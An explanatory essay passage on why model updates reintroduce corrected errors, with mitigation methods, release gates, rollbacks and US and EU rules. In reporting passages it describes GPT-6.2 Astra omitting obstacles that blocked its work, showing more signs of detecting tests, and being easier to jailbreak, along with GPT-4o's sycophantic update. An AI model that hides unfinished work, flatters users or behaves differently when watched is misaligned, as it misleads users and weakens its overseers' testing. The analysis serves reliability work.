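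A new model can misclassify an example that the old model got right, even if the example stays in the dataset with the right label. When Yan and colleagues tracked one new model during training, the rate of these flips was higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. The old model had probably learned some of the training pictures individually, and the new one had to learn them again.

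### New categories and new architectures

Adding categories to a classifier is particularly disruptive. Yan and colleagues trained one classifier on 500 categories and another on those 500 plus 500 more, then tested both on pictures from the original 500. The error rate rose from 19.3% to 23.7%, and on 8.05% of the pictures the first classifier was right and the second was wrong. That was the highest such rate in their experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

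*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes this to a shrinking margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its nearest rival. Suppose a camera system gives a picture of a school bus a score of 4 for "school bus" and 2 for "lorry", a margin of 2. The developers then add the category "airport shuttle", which scores 3.9 on the same picture. The system is still right, but the margin is now 0.1, so a slight shift in the scores at the next training run can make the answer wrong, even though the old model was confident.

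When engineers change the architecture, the old parameters no longer fit the network, so any correction they made by editing parameters or adding a patch is lost. Corrections in the training data can carry over, but the new network has to learn them again and may learn a different rule from the same examples. A new language model may also split text into different pieces, including the date in the hotel guest's message.

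Replacing a network with a larger one can cause fewer new errors than retraining it. When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18, 6.44% of the pictures flipped from right to wrong. Replacing it with the larger ResNet-50 flipped 4.89%, and replacing it with DenseNet-161, which has a different design, flipped 4.03%. The larger networks make fewer errors overall, which leaves fewer chances for a flip. But some flips remain even after years of progress. Replacing AlexNet, which won a famous image recognition contest in 2012, with ResNet-152 greatly reduces the error rate but flips about 3% of the pictures from right to wrong.

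Cai and colleagues found that changing a parser's design caused slightly more flips than changing only the random seed. The rate on whole sentences was 3.84% with the new design and 3.44% to 3.67% with a new seed, so most of the flips would probably have happened without the new design. For a no-repeat standard, the greater danger of a new architecture is that it discards every correction made directly in the old parameters.

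### A changed training goal

Developers often train language models to maximise a score called a reward. A change in the reward can favour behaviour that causes an old error. Suppose the corrected hotel assistant asks guests what they mean by an ambiguous date. Some guests complain about long conversations, so the chain retrains the assistant with a reward of 1 for each right booking, minus 0.1 for each question. Asking about the date earns 0.9. If the assistant guesses the date correctly 96% of the time, guessing earns 0.96 on average.

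Training will therefore favour guessing. With 10,000 ambiguous dates a year, about 400 guests get the wrong month, while the chain's measure of success goes up. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to use negative flips to measure losses from preference alignment, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer.

Recent commercial models can also get worse at one behaviour while improving on others. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the successors to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle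 that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

A new reward, such as one that favoured reports that sounded complete, could produce this pattern, but so could new data or chance differences between training runs. OpenAI compared how often the models omitted obstacles, so the comparison doesn't establish that a particular corrected case came back. It does show that a new version can be better overall but worse at something a user relies on, in this case reporting unfinished work honestly.

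OpenAI also found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, and adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, welcomed the plain reporting but said the loss of resistance was only partly mitigated. He also distrusts the unchanged scores on the other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and a model that behaves better during tests can pass a regression test for an error that it still makes with customers.

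SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, found a more clear-cut regression in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the right response is to refuse requests for help with evading screening. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused when SecureBio tested them without the separate classifiers that check for dangerous biology. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

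Variants with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio found it by switching off the outer protection and repeating a test that older models had passed. The variants it tested shared a checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) but differed in how OpenAI had configured their safeguards, so the lapse may have come from the configuration rather than the training.

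### Fixes left behind in prompts and code

OpenAI substantially reduced the omitted obstacles by adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent. But a developer who uses the same model in another program does not automatically get those instructions. Such a fix can also disappear when a company changes the software around the model, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

Suppose the hotel chain replaces its assistant with a model from another supplier. The old assistant had an instruction about British dates, a stored answer for a common question, and a guard that compared each booking with the guest's message. The new supplier's engineers write their own instructions, and nobody tells them why the old ones mentioned dates. They keep the guard, but the new assistant writes dates as "6 May" instead of "2026-05-06". If the guard recognises only the old format, it blocks nothing.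 The new model may never have learned to read dates the British way, and nobody needed to check for this while the old fixes were working.

Even code that engineers carry over unchanged can stop working if the model around it changes. Waymo says its school bus recall began when a new release changed the predictions that older features relied on.

### How many answers new language models lose

Real releases often change the data, the reward and the architecture at once. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured the combined effect of such changes in updates to four families of open language models. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025. The tests covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).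 Each model always output its most likely next word, so random word choices could not cause a flip.

The table gives the conditional negative flip rate, the percentage of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong:

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
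| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, and all 30 had negative flips. On HumanEval, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of these. In the most extreme case, Mistral's update raised its overall MATH score by 1.8 percentage points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu also examined the much bigger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but treated it separately because Llama 2 had answered so few questions correctly.

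Some of these rates exaggerate what a user would lose. GPQA has four options per question, and the old models got only about 30% right, so many of their right answers were lucky guesses. A new model that also guesses will get three-quarters of those wrong. The programming tests are small, so 10 failures in 43 problems could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 38%. Each model also answered each question only once. Sheng and Lu cite Jon-Paul Cacioli (2026), who argues that repeated answers show more reliably what has changed.

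Stronger models should lose fewer correct answers, because the negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate. A model that gets 98% of cases right can have a negative flip rate of at most 2%. But if a company had corrected 500 errors and 2% came back, ten errors would still return. At 2.6%, the lowest rate in the table, 13 would return.

### Predicting which answers will flip

If engineers could predict the flips, they could check those cases first or have a person handle them. The old model's uncertainty helps predict flips on some tests, but not reliably. Sheng and Lu ranked answers by how unsure the old model was, then measured the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranked above a randomly chosen answer that survived. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Ranking by uncertainty scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, where it was sometimes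 worse than chance. Yan and colleagues had earlier found that pictures classified with less certainty flip more often, but that uncertainty doesn't clearly separate the flips from the rest.

The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On code and harder mathematics, engineers could often improve the prediction by also measuring how much the update had changed the probabilities of the words in the answer. No signal was always the best, even for the same task, and combining several rarely beat the best one alone. Sheng and Lu suggest that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision, whereas a program can be fluent throughout and still fail because of one line.

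Prediction also became harder under realistic conditions. The best scores applied only to questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, as a company without an answer key would have to, the MMLU-Pro scores for predictions based on the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. This matters less for known errors, because the company has already recorded the right answers.

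They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three combinations they report, this caught between 29% and 40% of the flips when they used the better of the two signals they compared. They chose the signals after seeing the results, which a company preparing a new release could not do.

Researchers disagree about whether the size of the change in a model's outputs predicts how much it forgets. They usually measure this change, or drift, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer y, it compares the old model's probability, P(y), with the new model's, Q(y):

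KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

This measure of drift is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal concluded in *RL's Razor* (2025) that it is a strong and consistent predictor of forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Howard Chen and colleagues found its value limited and inconsistent. Sheng and Lu point out that both teams fine-tuned models under controlled conditions and measured the total amount forgotten. Sheng and Lu's later study looked at individual answers in real releases. Its results give some support to each side, since drift improved the predictions on MATH for three of the five main updates but helped little on GSM8K.

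Even if a larger KL divergence does mean more forgetting overall, a company can't use it to tell which of its 500 corrections have been lost. KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities changed, not whether the change was for the better. Suppose the old model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. If an update raises the right answer to 0.9, the divergence is 0.31 and the model has improved. If it lowers the right answer to 0.45, the divergence is only 0.05, but the wrong answer is now more likely than the right one.

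Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren have come closer to predicting individual losses. Their method uses the results of many earlier fine-tuning runs to find which new tasks cause errors on which old examples. It could suit a company that repeatedly fine-tunes the same model, but a new model would have no such record, so the company would still have to run all its regression tests.

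## Updating the model without losing earlier fixes

Developers can change the training so that an update undoes fewer earlier corrections. It may still undo some, so they also have to test each new version before release and monitor it afterwards.

### Tying the new model to the old one

Yan and colleagues, who introduced the negative flip rate, also proposed a way to lower it, which they call positive-congruent training. It adds a penalty to the usual loss L when the new model's scores move away from the old model's, with extra weight on examples that the old model got right:

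total loss = L + λ Σ [α + β·c(x)] · ½‖new(x) − old(x)‖²

Here new(x) and old(x) are the lists of scores that the two models give to the possible labels for example x, and c(x) is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each example gets the weight α, plus β if the old model got it right, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

Suppose the old model gives a picture of a school bus a score of 4 for "school bus" and 2 for "lorry", and the half-trained new model gives it 3 and 3.5. Half the squared distance between the two sets of scores is ½(1² + 1.5²) = 1.625. If α is 1 and β is 5, the penalty is (1 + 5) × 1.625 = 9.75, because the old model was right. If the old model had been wrong, the penalty for the same distance would be 1.625.

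Yan and colleagues trained the small image classifier ResNet-18 twice on the same pictures and tried different weights for the second version:

| α | β | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (ordinary training) | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

On the 50,000 test pictures, the best weights prevented about 2,000 negative flips and added only 90 errors overall. But the error rates imply that the version with the penalty also kept more of the old model's mistakes. The ordinary second version corrected an old mistake on about 6.4% of the pictures, whereas the version with the penalty did so on only 2.1%.

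A company that uses this method should therefore remove the penalty from the examples it is trying to correct. At the next update, the corrected version becomes the old model, and the penalty helps preserve the correction.

The method helped much less when the new model had to learn 500 extra categories, lowering the flip rate only from 8.05% to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, published in November 2025, describes a method for this case. It gives every new category a score bonus during training, which makes the old categories harder to get right. In the earlier example, the new category "airport shuttle" scored 3.9 on a picture of a school bus, just below the right answer's 4. With a bonus of 1.5, the shuttle's score counts as 5.4, so training has to widen the bus's lead. The developers remove the bonus after training, and the wider lead remains.

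The bonus alone makes the model worse at the new categories, so the method also keeps the model close to two others, the old one and a new one trained in the ordinary way. On ImageNet, the flip rate fell from 9.15% to between 6.0% and 6.1%, depending on how the method measured distance between models. Positive-congruent training gave 7.6% to 8.1% in the same test. Overall error was 32.88% with ordinary training and 32.76% or 34.12% with the new method.

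Even the better of those two results has a drawback besides the need to train the extra model. Error on the old categories fell from 28.4% to 24.7%, but overall error hardly changed, so error on the new categories rose from about 37% to 41%. A company that added a category because customers needed it might not want that tradeoff.

### Averaging the parameters

A simpler method needs no change to the training loss. Developers fine-tune the old model on the enlarged dataset, then mix the parameters from before and after:

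θ = sθ_old + (1 − s)θ_new

where s is the old model's share. The toy lane model shows how this can rescue a correction. After its first correction, with parameters of 1.6 and 1.2, it got only the closed lane right. After the second, with 0.9 and 1.2, it got only the open lane right. A mixture with 60% of the first and 40% of the second has parameters of 1.32 and 1.2. The closed lane then scores 1.03 and the open one 0.92, so both answers are right. Equal shares would have failed, because the closed lane would have scored 0.99.

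*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on classifiers that identify a user's intent from a short message. On requests to a voice assistant, ordinary retraining reached 83.4% accuracy with a flip rate of 3.3%. Averaging reached the same accuracy and cut the flip rate to 1.4%. On banking questions, averaging cut the flip rate from 3.0% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.5%.

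Developers can choose s after training and raise it if users complain about lost behaviour, without retraining. But the two models must have the same architecture, and the new one must start from the old one's parameters. When Schumann and colleagues mixed the old model with one they had trained separately, most of the mixtures were much less accurate than either model. The method also did not help a news classifier that gained a fourth topic, where the flip rate was 3.5% before mixing and 3.6% after.

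### Replaying old corrections, or starting again

Replay means mixing examples from earlier training into each new run. If developers choose these examples at random, they can leave out some corrections entirely. Suppose a company has made 500 corrections, each with ten training examples, and replays a random 15% of its old data. Each correction has about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of having none of its examples replayed, so about 98 of the 500 would be missing. Corrective examples are few enough that a company can replay all of them.

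*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model runs the whole process of correcting a smaller model, from sorting its failures to training and testing the next version. The system always starts from the original base model rather than the last fine-tuned one, and trains it on corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers, and replayed examples.

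When each update restarts training, the dataset fully describes what the developers have taught the model. If a correction is missing, they can look for the gap in the data, and they can undo an update by going back to the previous dataset. But a restart also erases everything the dataset leaves out, including corrections that engineers made directly in the parameters. When Pioneer Agent updates a model it has already fine-tuned, its recipe replays only 10 to 20% of the earlier training data. A company with a no-repeat standard would have to keep the full set of corrections.

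Starting again can also cause more flips than fine-tuning the old model. In Schumann and colleagues' tests with extra data, it gave a higher flip rate on all three tasks, for example 3.0% against 1.6% on banking questions. In a simulation where up to 40% of incoming maths examples were harmful, Pioneer Agent raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.2%, while plain retraining on everything lowered it from 71.6% to 64.7%. But Pioneer Agent also filtered out the harmful examples, which probably explains most of the difference, so its results don't settle the matter.

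### Attacks that used to fail

In security, attackers may look for old cases that a model gets wrong after an update. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which criminals reuse old malware, or a slightly altered version, because the detector no longer recognizes it.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied image classifiers attacked with small pixel changes. They counted a robustness negative flip when the search for an attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. This happened on roughly 2 to 6% of images, even when the new model resisted attacks better on average.

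Their remedy finds the most damaging change to each training image and trains the new model on the altered image. If the old model still classifies that image correctly, a penalty keeps the new model's scores close to the old model's. Another penalty keeps them close to the scores of the more robust model that the developers want to install, so that the update keeps its general improvement.

Angioni and colleagues' method lowered the average rate of robustness flips only slightly over ten updates, from 4.9% to 4.7%. Ordinary negative flips fell by one percentage point. The method's main advantage is over positive-congruent training, which lowered ordinary flips by 1.6 points but raised robustness flips to 16%. A company that protects only its ordinary test cases can therefore make its system much easier to attack. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the problem but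 does not prevent it.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that up to 3 to 6% of the malware a detector had caught escaped it after an update, even with replay and other methods designed to prevent forgetting. Those methods aim to keep average accuracy from falling. The fall equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so it is zero when a detector misses three threats it used to catch and catches three it used to miss. Adding the penalty from positive-congruent training cut the new misses by up to half, and detection stayed competitive in most cases.

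### Why some flips remain

Ideally, a developer would forbid negative flips altogether. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* explains that Xie and colleagues first required the flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit, but then replaced that requirement with a penalty so that they could train the model. A penalty adds to the loss when flips occur, but training can still produce them if they lower the rest of the loss by enough.

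None of these methods eliminated flips in the experiments. Yan and colleagues combined 16 networks into one classifier, which needed about 16 times the computing of a single network, and the flip rate was still 1.70%. Schumann and colleagues got the flip rate as low as 0.5% on banking questions by averaging eight new models with the old one, which still means about 20 new errors in a test of 4,000 questions.

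Every correction adds something that later training has to preserve. The scorer with two weights could satisfy two conditions but not three. A large network can satisfy many more, but nobody can predict when a new correction will conflict with an old one. Even without conflicts, if each of 500 corrections independently has a 99.9% chance of surviving an update, the chance that all of them survive is 61%.

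### An update that passed its tests

The next safeguard is testing before release, but it can fail, as it did at OpenAI. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

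The update did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other signals were positive. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because people often like to hear that they are right.

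OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Release testing can protect against a known error only if somebody has written a test for it, and a company shouldn't skip that test because a change seems minor.

### A sample release gate

A release gate is the written list of conditions that a new version must meet before it goes to the copies. The hotel chain's gate might read as follows:

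| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Known errors | The assistant produces no forbidden outcome in any run of any stored test for a known error |
| Model without guards | The engineers repeat those tests with the guards off and report every failure to the person who approves the release |
| Guards | Each guard blocks its own test cases, written in the new version's output format |
| Ordinary requests | The new version fails at most 12 of 2,000 randomly chosen recent requests that the current version handled correctly |
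| Groups of requests | It fails at most five of 200 such requests in any listed group, such as guests who write in French |
| Testers' doubts | If a tester reports odd behaviour, the release waits until somebody has written and run a test for it |
| Way back | The engineers have restored the previous version in a trial |

The limit of 12 gives the chain 95% confidence that the new version fails less than 1% of the requests that work today. A version that failed exactly 1% would have a 4% chance of passing. A good version that failed 0.5% would still be rejected about one time in five, but the chain could make such rejections rarer by testing more requests.

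A version fails the gate if it repeats any known error even once, so a version that very rarely repeats one can still fail. With 500 corrections and one test for each, run ten times, a version that fails an average of one run in 10,000 has a 39% chance of failing the gate. Engineers should still look for the cause of every such failure.

Pioneer Agent's gate is less strict. By default, a new version must score at least 96% on the failures it is meant to correct. It can lose no more than two cases from a sample that worked before, and no more than two from the previous version's test set. Atreja and colleagues compare this to a ratchet, in which each update keeps the gains of the last. But each of ten updates could lose two cases, and the gate does not check a test set from three versions ago. These rules suit a company that wants steady improvement, but a company that has promised never to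 repeat a known error would need stricter ones.

The gate needs a rule for exceptions, or people will invent one under pressure. The hotel chain could allow two:

- The test is wrong. Two experts who did not build the new version must agree on this independently, and the engineers then correct the test and run it on both versions.
- The error can no longer happen. The chain has switched off the feature concerned, or an exact guard blocks the forbidden action.

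Someone outside the release team signs each exception, and the exception expires at the next update. A better average never justifies an exception. If the chain needs an urgent security fix and the only available version brings back the date error, the chain can stop the assistant from changing bookings until the engineers have corrected the error.

The gate should also cover changes to the parts around the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures which individual queries get worse when developers replace a retriever, the component that searches for relevant documents. If the hotel's new retriever finds last year's breakfast hours, the assistant can repeat an old error without any change to its parameters.

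### Silent running and staged release

Before a new version controls anything, developers can run it beside the old one. Both receive the same inputs, but only the old version acts, and the developers study the cases where the two disagree. In the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet two stopped school buses a day, a week of this testing would include 42,000 encounters with stopped buses. If the new version chose to pass one bus in 1,000, it would make that mistake about 42 times without endangering a child, because the cars would not act on its decisions.

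As with a replayed recording, the comparison becomes inaccurate once the new version would have driven differently. Silent running therefore works best for single decisions, such as whether a bus's lights are flashing or which date to book. It also needs enough computing power to run two models, and it misses errors that both versions make.

In a staged release, the new version controls only a few cars at first. Thirty cars would meet 420 stopped buses in a week. If the new version failed at one bus in 1,000, the company would have a 34% chance of seeing the problem. Three hundred cars would meet 4,200 buses and almost certainly reveal it, but by then the company should expect about four repeats of the error. Releasing to the whole fleet would cause about 42 in the same week.

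OpenAI moved much faster with the GPT-4o update. After the small user trial, it started the general release on a Thursday and finished the next day, before it understood the problem. User feedback and internal signals made the problem clear by Sunday.

### Going back to the old version

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. A rollback can be slow even when the company runs all the copies in its own data centres. Cars also have to download and install the software, and Waymo's June 2026 rollout took 13 days.

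Developers need to keep the old model's instructions, guards, search tool and data formats as well as its parameters, because the model may depend on them. A rollback that restores only some of these creates a combination that nobody has tested. Pioneer Agent had a much easier case. When one of its new versions scored 98.5%, down from 99.3%, it kept the previous version.

Rolling back can also bring back an error. Suppose version 8 corrects the way a car responds to police hand signals but causes it to pass school buses again. Version 7 handles the buses correctly but still ignores the hand signals. If the remedy date for hand signals has passed, the next hand-signal failure by a car returned to version 7 is a repeat. The company may have to restrict where the cars drive until version 9 is ready, because neither version corrects both errors.

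A company could instead keep both versions running and send doubtful cases to the old one. In Sheng and Lu's trial, the old model avoided some of the new one's errors but also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Only one of the three updates they describe clearly benefited, gaining 1.8 percentage points on a programming test, or three problems out of 164.

Known errors suit this arrangement better, because the company has already defined the situations in the error class. If code can recognise an ambiguous date, it can send every message containing one to the version that reads dates correctly. But the company then has to maintain the old version as well, and engineers must test the extra path that each such rule adds.

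### Watching for a recurrence

After release, the company should count the failures and the exposures in each error class. Complaints and citations miss some failures, so staff also need to check a random sample of exposures.

A guard's log can give an early warning that an update has undone a fix. Suppose the hotel's guard blocked two wrong dates a week before an update and blocks 100 a week after it. No guest has received a wrong booking, but the model has lost its correction and only the guard now prevents the error. The engineers should treat the update as failed and restore the correction before somebody changes the guard.

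After the remedy date, any failure that fits the written description of the error class is a repeat. Engineers can then look for the cause by replaying the saved case on the current version and on the version that first carried the correction:

- If only the current version fails, a later update probably undid the correction.
- If both fail, the correction never covered this situation, so the company needs more tests as well as a new correction.
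- If neither fails, the saved case may lack something important, the failure may be random, or another part of the system may have caused it.

Waymo could make this comparison for the closed freeway lanes its cars entered in autumn 2026. If the June software handles the October recordings correctly, a later release probably caused the error. If the June software also fails, the original correction was too narrow.

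During a staged release, copies run different versions, so every log entry has to include the version number, which can help engineers find a bad update. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 cars have the new version, all the cars meet buses equally often, and the first three failures all involve those 300. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of that would be one in 1,000 (0.1³).

Copies that run older versions may also lack the correction. A car that spends six weeks in a repair shop, for example, may return with software from before the remedy date. The company can prevent this by having each copy check its version before it starts work and shut down if the version is too old. Without this check, the company can't truthfully say that every copy has the correction.

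### The case for freezing the model

The surest way to avoid negative flips is to stop updating the model. A frozen model keeps every correction in its parameters, and its test results still apply. Yan and colleagues noted in 2020 that companies seldom updated trained models, despite steady progress in research, because a change could break the systems built around them.

A frozen model also keeps its faults. If somebody discovers a new one, the company can only add a guard, restrict the model's use or withdraw it. The model also becomes outdated as the world changes. Ghiani and colleagues cite a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day, so a frozen detector would soon miss much of the malware it was built to catch. Driving conditions change more slowly, but a car's model still has to handle new road layouts and unfamiliar school buses. Even a frozen model may behave differently if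 the software around it changes.

Freezing makes most sense for a small model that does one narrow task in stable conditions, such as reading dates on a standard form. In a larger system, a company could freeze the component that detects flashing lights and update the rest. The company would still have to test the whole system, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

Most other models need updates, but perhaps fewer of them. If each update has a 61% chance of preserving all 500 corrections, a company that updates every month has a one in 400 chance of keeping them all for a year. With four updates a year, the chance is about 14%. However, larger updates may lose more corrections each time, and they make the cause of a failure harder to identify, as OpenAI found when it combined changes that had each looked harmless. A company that updates four times a year should therefore still test each change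 separately, then test the combination as if it were new.

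## What regulators and courts can demand

None of the main American and European rules requires that a known error never recur, even after a company has corrected the error, tested the correction and kept it through several updates. The rules require a reasonable remedy, a process for finding and correcting faults, or compensation for people injured by a fault.

### The American duty to remedy a defect

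The US vehicle recall statute (49 U.S.C. § 30120) requires a manufacturer that gives notice of a safety defect to remedy it free of charge. The manufacturer can repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair but does not repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or pay the refund.

This section of the law requires a reasonable remedy but sets no maximum failure rate for repaired vehicles. If the Secretary of Transportation doubts a remedy, the department can hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has "reasonably met" its duties. If the manufacturer has not, the department must order specific action.

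Congress wrote these remedies for people who buy cars. Waymo owns every car in its school bus recall, so it would be paying any refund to itself. It told NHTSA in its report that there were no owners or dealers to notify. The section provides no remedy for a child waiting to board a school bus, because the child doesn't own the car.

The same section has a stricter rule for rental companies. They must stop renting out a recalled car within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if it covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. If no remedy exists yet, they can rent out the car only after taking interim steps, listed in the notice, that eliminate the risk. This rule probably doesn't cover Waymo, because its passengers buy rides rather than rent cars. A similar rule would suit a robotaxi fleet, because it would keep the cars out of the dangerous situation until the correction was ready.

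### How a recall query works

NHTSA can open a recall query if a remedy appears inadequate or a recall too narrow, according to the consultancy Stout's *Q & A about Q's*. Queries usually start after owners complain that their repaired vehicles still fail, according to *Part III Navigating NHTSA*, a guide by the law firm Honigman. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists a target of eight months for finishing a query, so the one into Waymo's school bus remedy should end by early July 2027.

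An earlier NHTSA query about Tesla shows what the agency looks for. In December 2023 Tesla recalled its cars with Autopilot because the system's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a five-part software update that included larger warnings and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes of cars that had the update. In nine of them the car hit something in its path, in six it lost traction, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering but not the cruise control. The agency also tested the update with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the driver warnings began.

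Twenty crashes alone do not show whether the remedy worked, because the number depends on how far the cars drove. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for the date each car received it. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how well each part of the remedy would prevent crashes. With these figures, the agency could calculate crash rates before and after the remedy and compare the change with any prediction Tesla had made.

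The letter also covers whether the remedy would last. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one part since the recall. Another part was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on and off, even while driving. So a company can install a remedy in every car without knowing how many cars are using it.

A recall query is an investigation and doesn't order anyone to do anything. NHTSA usually defers to the manufacturer's choice of repair, and Honigman notes that it can't force a different one without a hearing. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, the agency threatened penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million, for failing to answer its questions, not for passing another bus (NHTSA). The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 14 January 2026 that involved a bus on a special-needs route, but it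 can only recommend changes.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider of such a system must keep monitoring it after sale by actively collecting and analysing data on its performance, according to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 72*. The law firm CMS says the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective action.

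Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, such as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and then to investigate it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody has died. If the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

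The Act also allows for systems that continue to learn after sale. Under Article 15, developers must limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Under Article 43, a substantial change normally requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the original one. A system could therefore retrain many times under a single assessment. The provider's plans could include a test for every known error, but these articles do not explicitly require one.

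The Act thus mainly requires providers to follow a process and to correct a system that falls short of its requirements. If a provider monitored its hiring software properly, reported a discriminatory decision and corrected the model, a later repeat of the error would not automatically be a breach.

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, few of the requirements covered by the monitoring duty are in force. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law, and a hotel's booking assistant is not on the high-risk list, so neither would normally fall under these provisions.

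### Updates under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, which date from 1985. Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer must compensate people for damage caused by a defective product even if it took every care. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and any earlier recall.

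A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the software was still under the manufacturer's control. If an update undid a correction and a car then injured somebody, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it went on sale.

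The directive comes closer than the other rules to making a company liable for every repeat, but it applies only when the repeat causes damage of a listed kind, such as injury, damage to property or loss of data. A person has no claim under it when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or when a wrong hotel booking costs a guest only money. The directive also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so a company doesn't admit a defect just by releasing an improvement.

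### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

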